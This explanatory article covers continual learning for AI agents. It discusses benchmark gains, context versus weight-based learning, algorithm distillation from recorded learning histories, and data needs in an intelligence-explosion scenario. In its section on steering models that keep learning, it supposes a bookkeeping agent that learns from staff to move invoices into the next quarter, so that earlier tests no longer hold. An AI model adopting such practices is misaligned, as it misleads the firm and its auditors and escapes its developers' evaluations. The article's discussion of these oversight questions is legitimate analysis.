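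Newer models also learn faster. On 18 tasks where models start at about the same level, the amount they improve in two hours grew roughly eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. The team describes this as doubling about every three months.

However, Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and only 0.4 in the last two hours. Its weights never changed, and each task started afresh, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would be better at the next task. An employee's first six months are valuable largely because they make the next six more productive. *EdgeBench* also leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is operating a screen, and its agents can practise far more than most jobs allow. In one run, GPT-5.5 submitted 224 versions of an analysis, 27 of which brought a noticeable improvement.

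### Context or weights

One answer to Patel is to give a model enough context to hold its first six months at work. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers now mostly treat continual learning as a problem of managing context. On 42 tasks in *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000.

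In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel accepts that this might be enough but doubts it because of the memory required. Llama 3 70B, an open language model, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. FDM-1's compact format turns a working month of screen video into 96 million tokens, which would take about 31 terabytes per user at that rate. Newer designs store less, but the memory they need still grows with experience.

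The alternative is to move what the model learned into its weights. Patel describes doing this with on-policy self-distillation, which uses two copies of the model. One copy has the whole session in its context, and the other, which doesn't, is trained to make similar predictions. He thinks this is better than training the model to predict everything that happened in the session, because people don't get better at a job by memorising each day. That is also a reason not to simply train an agent to imitate recordings of its own work.

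### Could recordings teach a model to learn?

p(doom) hopes that cloning months of human work will teach models to learn as they go. A long recording might show an accountant struggling with a new program on Monday and using it easily by Friday. To predict Friday's clicks from everything since Monday, a model would have to capture how the accountant improved. It might then improve in the same way at a task of its own, as its own history grew.

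Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a language model can imitate a person called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning process that changes him. Joe's brain changes as he studies, and each new idea builds on earlier ones. A model with fixed weights has to reproduce the effects of all those changes through temporary calculations. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a large learning process leads after millions of steps is to run it, which is no longer imitation.

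A commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment, which nobody has run, in which a model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed and then given a linear algebra textbook. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard new problems, because each sentence of the book, and of any notes the model made, would depend on ideas missing from its weights.

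The closest real test is Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, from DeepMind. The method has three steps:

1. Train a separate reinforcement learning agent on each of many tasks, and save everything it does from its first clumsy attempts until it has mastered the task.
2. Train one model to predict the next action in these histories, with several earlier attempts and their rewards as context.
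3. Freeze the model's weights and give it a new task.

The second step is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the model copies agents that are still learning. In one task, the model moves around a grid of 9 by 9 squares and has 20 moves per attempt to find an invisible goal. It observes only its position and whether it has just earned a reward. Over repeated attempts, it found the goal and then used what it had learned to return there, without any change to its weights.

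For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained a second model the same way, but only on expert play. It mostly failed to explore or improve. When they gave both models examples of mediocre play as context, the expert-trained model stayed at about that level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly perfect.

The results also held beyond the training tasks. An invisible key and an invisible door can be arranged in a grid in 6,561 ways. The model saw fewer than 2,000 of these arrangements in training and did nearly as well as possible when tested on mostly new ones. In a game with ten slot machines, the odd-numbered machines usually paid best during training, while the even-numbered ones usually paid best during the test. The model still did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied.

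This supports one important claim by p(doom), that recordings of people learning can teach a model something that recordings of experts don't. Most existing recordings are closer to the expert kind, because people who make tutorials and the experts recorded for VideoCUA already know the programs they're using.

Byrnes is cautious about the result. All the grid tasks have the same structure, so the model may have learned a search routine, such as wandering until it gets a reward and then returning to the same square. That routine is useful for learning where a goal is, but not for learning a job like accounting.

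### From a dark grid to an office

| | Grid and maze tasks | Learning an office job |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one attempt | 20 to 50 moves | Often thousands of actions |
| Choices at each step | 5 to 8 | Any key, or a click anywhere on the screen |
| Feedback | A reward signal after every move | Usually late, and often not in the recording |
| Examples of learning | 2,000 to 4,000 complete histories | Hardly any in public |

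The model needed two to four whole attempts in its context to learn well. If one attempt is closing a month's accounts, two to four attempts span two to four months of work, or roughly 190 to 380 times as much video as FDM-1 can take in. Laskin and colleagues name long tasks as the method's main limitation. Skills that people pick up within an hour, such as navigating a new menu, would fit much better.

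Collecting the examples would also be hard. Recording 2,000 people for a working month each would produce 320,000 hours of recordings, eight times as many as Standard Intelligence has from contractors, and the people would have to be learning something new that month. A company could record new employees, but they learn partly from colleagues' explanations away from the screen, and the recording would then show a sudden improvement with no visible cause.

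Developers might shorten the histories. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt, the model learned a faster version of the original algorithm, because each attempt it saw was clearly better than the last. But *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which extends the method to continuous movement, warns that learning becomes unstable when the histories are too sparse. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls the choice of histories the critical part of the design. Months of real office work would be very noisy, and the survey notes that noisy histories can make it unclear what the model should learn.

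### Steering a model that keeps learning

Standard Intelligence thinks transformative AI must build skills far outside its training data. Models that can do this would also be harder to control. The company believes present alignment techniques are "insufficient to predictably and safely steer" a model that learns as well as a person, and it is using part of its new money to study small versions of the problem in controlled environments. One reason for concern is that many methods of testing and training models assume the model stays the same afterwards, according to *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk at a research conference on lifelong learning.

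Suppose a developer tests a bookkeeping agent in January and finds that it never changes the date on an invoice. In February, the agent learns from a firm's staff that moving an invoice into the next quarter pleases the manager. The January test is now out of date, and each firm's copy of the agent may have changed in a different way. An agent that can learn a firm's good habits can also learn its bad ones, including any that somebody teaches it on purpose.

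### Is it pointless to teach skills in advance?

Patel (2025) writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies spend heavily on training models to use web browsers, Excel and other software. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general AI isn't close if they won't. He notes that people don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use.

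Patel was writing mainly about reinforcement learning, but he quotes the researcher Beren Millidge making a similar point about behaviour cloning of experts' work. The dilemma therefore also applies to recordings that companies collect to teach particular programs.

But "pointless" is too strong. Patel himself accepts that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once and share the result between all its copies. If an agent needed 20 hours to learn a spreadsheet program, and a million firms each had to teach their own copy of the agent, the agents would spend 20 million hours in total, nearly twice the length of Standard Intelligence's whole video collection.

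His argument is stronger for knowledge that only one workplace needs. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks, so building a separate training set for each task in each laboratory would cost more than it saved. Recordings from other laboratories wouldn't solve this either.

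The dilemma doesn't apply to p(doom)'s more ambitious hope, which is that recordings can teach a model how to learn. If they can, collecting recordings is a way to get models that learn on the job, so the arrival of such models wouldn't make the effort pointless. So far, the evidence that recordings can teach this comes from experiments with grids, slot machines and a simulated maze.

A model that learned on the job would still need something to learn from, and watching an experienced employee for a week is an obvious choice. If models got better at learning this way, one firm's recordings could become more valuable and a collection of millions of hours less necessary.

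### Data and an intelligence explosion

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, takes this idea much further. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress keeps speeding up. Forethought argues that automating the economy need not take the millions of trajectories of every job that sceptics expect, because automated AI researchers could first invent a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does.

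Such an algorithm might come from maths and coding problems, but Forethought expects it to work on other jobs too. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

Forethought still expects a shortage of data to slow progress. People can supply demonstrations up to the level of the best experts, but beyond that AI has to produce work better than any existing example. AI-invented techniques will also lack the textbooks, forum posts and code that help models understand today's methods. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 4 months, and these problems make each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 6 months instead. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate.

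The argument depends on AI matching human researchers while it still learns inefficiently. Forethought accepts that missing data could significantly delay this, and suggests that developers might need to record AI researchers' screens, as p(doom) has begun to do. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for general AI. But inventors can build machines with abilities they lack themselves, as programmers have long done with chess programs that play much better than they do.

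Recordings matter again at the end of Forethought's scenario, when efficient learners have to pick up thousands of ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. At 160 hours a month, that is 640,000 hours per job, so a collection as large as Standard Intelligence's would cover only 17 jobs. Forethought thinks AI companies could persuade firms to take part by paying them very well or by training a private model for each one. Employees may be harder to persuade. Meta's attempt to record its own staff for its own models lasted about two months.
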